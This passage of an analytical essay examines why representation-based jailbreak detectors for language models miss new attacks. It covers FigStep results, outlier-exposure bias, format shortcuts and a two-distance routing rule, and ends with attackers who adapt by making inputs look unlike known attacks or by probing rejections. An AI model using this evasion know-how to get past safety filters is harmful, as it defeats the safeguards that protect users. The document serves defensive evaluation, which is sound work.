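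The guarantee also covers only inputs within a Mahalanobis distance of 1 from the cluster's centre. If a cluster follows a normal distribution in two directions, only 39% of its members are that close, and the share shrinks quickly as the number of directions grows. The proof is a sketch, and one of its steps bounds the error in the cluster's mean by a quantity that grows with the representation's full dimension, 256. A sharper argument might replace 256 with r, but the sketch doesn't include one.

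Even a complete proof of the bound wouldn't explain why KCD improved, because the bound concerns means and covariances, which KCD doesn't use. Five or ten new examples probably helped KCD by changing the projection.

A detector can miss attacks even when its score is accurate. If a new kind of attack overlaps with harmless requests in the representation, more examples will help the developer estimate the overlap more accurately but won't remove it.

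### A new attack that the detectors caught

The detectors did much better on FigStep's image-based attacks. Hua and colleagues trained the detectors on two other attack families from JailBreakV-28K and kept FigStep for the test. They report only combined results for all the test attacks, but these are good enough to set a minimum for how well the detectors did on FigStep.

On LLaVA's layer 16, MCD caught an average of 97.2% of attacks, so it missed about 25 of the 900 listed. FigStep supplied 150 of the 900. Even if every missed attack came from FigStep, MCD would have caught about 125 of those 150, or 83%. By the same calculation, KCD caught at least 65% of the FigStep attacks.

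Whether an attack is new to the detector therefore matters less than where it falls in the representation. A FigStep image has an unfamiliar format, but its request is openly harmful, so it may resemble the attacks at (4, 5) in the table. The multi-turn attacks conceal the signs of harm that the detector learned. The detectors may also have caught FigStep partly because it uses images, since most of the training examples with images were attacks. The benign test photographs limit this explanation, because a detector that rejected every image would have had an FPR of at least 45%.

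### When known attacks mislead the detector

Developers can only train on the attacks they have collected, which may cover only a small part of the range of possible attacks. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with points on a plane. When the example outliers surround the normal data, an ordinary classifier learns a boundary that encloses the normal data. When the outliers all lie on one side, the classifier draws a boundary on that side and accepts everything on the other, however far away it is. The best contrastive rule in the two-number example also does this, accepting any input with an intent below 2.29.

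According to Liznerski and colleagues, such skewed examples arise naturally if outliers are few or clustered, or if the data have many dimensions. All three conditions are plausible for a jailbreak filter. RCS, for instance, represents each input with 256 numbers and learns from 1,000 attacks in three collections.

However, Liznerski and colleagues call this picture "deceptively reasonable" because deep networks trained on photographs often didn't fit it. Even a single well-chosen outlier image gave an AUROC of 0.793 on their ImageNet test. The picture held up better with fewer than 32 outliers, with outliers that carried little information about the anomalies, and on simple images such as handwritten digits. In these cases, one-class methods that also trained on outliers did better than ordinary classifiers. They also warn that outlier examples help less when normal data are very diverse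 or anomalies are subtle. Requests to a public chatbot are diverse, and the multi-turn attacks are subtle, so the photograph results offer limited reassurance.

Training on the wrong anomalies can also make a detector worse than training on none. In *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021) compared Deep SVDD, a one-class method, with Deep SAD, which extends it by also training on labelled anomalies. They set both detectors to the same target false positive rate and measured how many anomalies of each kind each detector caught.

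In one test, tops were the normal class and shirts were the labelled anomalies. Deep SAD caught far more pullovers, which resemble shirts, than Deep SVDD did. But for classes unlike shirts, such as boots, its recall was similar to Deep SVDD's or much lower. The effect was larger in data on the misuse of mobile phone frequencies. Training on one kind of misuse raised recall on that kind and a similar one from almost zero to above 93%, while recall on two dissimilar kinds fell by more than 50%.

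The losses depended on how closely the labelled anomalies resembled the normal data. When Ye and colleagues used sneakers instead of shirts as the labelled anomalies, recall reached at least 80% on sneakers, sandals, boots and bags, and changed little on other classes. They suggest that labelled anomalies close to the normal data change the scores more. A mixture of shirts and sneakers improved recall on most classes but still reduced it on trousers, which are relatively unlike both.

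The attacks that developers most need to add to a jailbreak filter's training data may be the riskiest to add. Multi-turn attacks lie close to benign requests, so learning to catch them could distort the filter's scores for other attacks. Hua and colleagues found no drop in performance on their original test data, but there could still be a drop on attacks in neither the original nor the added data, which Ye and colleagues' results suggest testing.

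### Learning the format instead of the intent

A detector can also learn a shortcut, a feature that separates the training examples but has no necessary connection to harm. If all the harmless examples are instructions and all the harmful ones are questions, a detector can classify them perfectly by checking whether each one is a question.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, looked for shortcuts in classifiers that read a language model's hidden states. The classifiers used the last token's state, as RCS does, but mainly from the final layer. They were at least 98% accurate on new examples from their training datasets. Wang and colleagues then trained them on harmless prompts from Alpaca and harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on other datasets.

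Across seven language models, the classifiers caught between 0% and 30.5% of HarmBench's harmful requests and between 0.4% and 43.4% of AdvBench's. Larger models didn't solve the problem, and one classifier using Gemma 3 27B caught none of the HarmBench requests while wrongly flagging about 10% of the harmless prompts from Dolly. A small change to the threshold wouldn't have fixed this, because the classifier scored some harmless prompts as more suspicious than any of the attacks.

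To find out what the classifiers had learned, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content in attack prompts while keeping their length and grammar. A question about making a bomb became one about making bread. They then used GPT-4o to reword the harmless versions so that their format changed as well. The table shows the results for AdvBench prompts and classifiers trained with Alpaca.

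| Model | Harmless versions wrongly flagged | Reworded harmless versions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 73.6% | 0.2% |

The meaning stayed harmless in both versions, so the format must explain most of the difference. The classifiers also relied on individual words, flagging 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts.

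Wang and colleagues also found that a naive Bayes classifier, which uses only counts of words and short phrases, was usually more than 95% accurate when the training and test data came from the same datasets. This is weaker evidence of a shortcut, because although a classifier could solve the test from surface features, one that recognized intent would solve it too.

Detectors for other problems have similar weaknesses. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied methods that use a model's internal representations to detect false statements in its answers. The best results on one popular dataset came largely from a spurious correlation, and all the methods performed close to randomly on data from other sources.

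### Does RCS learn shortcuts?

RCS may miss a new attack that uses the format of a benign dataset. The dataset term in its training objective rewards any feature that distinguishes two datasets, including format, so the projection may put the attack in the benign dataset's cluster.

However, MCD cannot be relying on dangerous-sounding words alone, because XSTest's harmful and harmless prompts use similar vocabulary and MCD rejected the harmful ones much more often. It missed about 25 attacks in the whole benchmark, so it must have caught at least 87% of XSTest's 200 harmful prompts. Based on its false positive rate, it rejected at most 61% of the harmless ones.

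Removing the dataset term also made MCD less accurate on datasets absent from training, which suggests that the term does more than teach shortcuts. It may help by keeping varied harmless inputs from collapsing into one group.

Wang and colleagues' method would be a more direct test. Developers could keep the format of RCS's test attacks, replace their content with something harmless, and count how many the detector still flags. They could also put harmful requests in the format of Alpaca instructions or MM-Vet questions and count how many it misses. The multi-turn tests likewise need harmless conversations of similar length and structure.

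### Can developers close the gap?

The simplest response to a new attack is to add examples of it quickly, and the SafeMTData result suggests that a handful may be enough. But the operator has to discover the attack first, and because the detector missed it, the examples must come from other sources, such as checks on the model's answers, user reports or deliberate testing. If attackers made 1,000 attempts before the update and the detector caught 11.2%, 888 would reach the model. Each update should also include harmless examples in the same format, because otherwise the detector may miss fewer attacks but reject more harmless inputs.

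Developers could instead combine a compact benign region with known attacks. Deep SAD does this, and Liznerski and colleagues use a related method called hypersphere classification. If d is an example's distance from the centre after a network has transformed it, the training loss is

- d² for a benign example
- −log(1 − e^(−d²)) for a malicious example

A malicious example adds about 1.51 to the loss at a distance of 0.5 from the centre but only 0.02 at a distance of 2, so training pushes it outwards. The network rejects any input it places far from the centre, including attacks unlike those in its training data, but misses attacks it places close to the centre.

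This restores some protection against the attack at (−4, 0), but a filter that rejects every input more than 3 from the benign centre again rejects 98% of the chest scan questions. A compact benign region also doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch unfamiliar anomalies, since the losses Ye and colleagues found on boots and trousers came from Deep SAD itself.

A more promising option is to let the filter send inputs that are far from both the benign and malicious groups to a slower check, such as a language model that reads the whole request, instead of classifying them itself. Suppose "far" means a distance of more than 3 from both centres, and the filter assigns all other inputs to the nearer group.

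| Input | Distance to benign | Distance to malicious | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar question (0, 0) | 0 | 4 | Pass |
| Known attack (4, 0) | 4 | 0 | Reject |
| Harmless scan question (0, 5) | 5 | 6.4 | Slower check |
| New attack (−4, 0) | 4 | 8 | Slower check |
| New attack (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | Pass |

The filter now sends both the scan question and the attack at (−4, 0) to the slower check instead of classifying them itself. If scan questions made up 5% of benign traffic, the filter would send between 5% and 6% of benign inputs to that check. If the check wrongly rejected 5% of those inputs, users would have about 5% of their scan questions rejected instead of 98%.

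KCD and MCD already compute the two distances this rule needs, but their published scores use only the difference between them. Adding the slower check would require a cut-off for what counts as "far", which developers could set using held-out examples from each group.

The rule still passes the attack at (1, 0) because that attack is close to benign examples. The rule also depends on the projection keeping unfamiliar inputs away from familiar ones. RCS trains its projection on six datasets, and the training objective doesn't require the projection to place new kinds of input outside those datasets' clusters. If the projection puts a new attack among the Alpaca instructions, the filter will pass it without a further check.

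### Attackers who respond to the filter

All the tests of RCS described here use fixed collections of attacks, whereas real attackers can change their methods after a rejection. To get past a one-class detector, they need inputs that look ordinary. With a contrastive detector, they can also lower an input's score by making it less like known attacks, even if it becomes no more like a benign input. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could study their method to get around it.

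Keeping the training examples and threshold secret might slow attackers down, but they could still learn by seeing which requests the detector rejects. Testing the detector against attacks designed to evade it would show how much protection remains.
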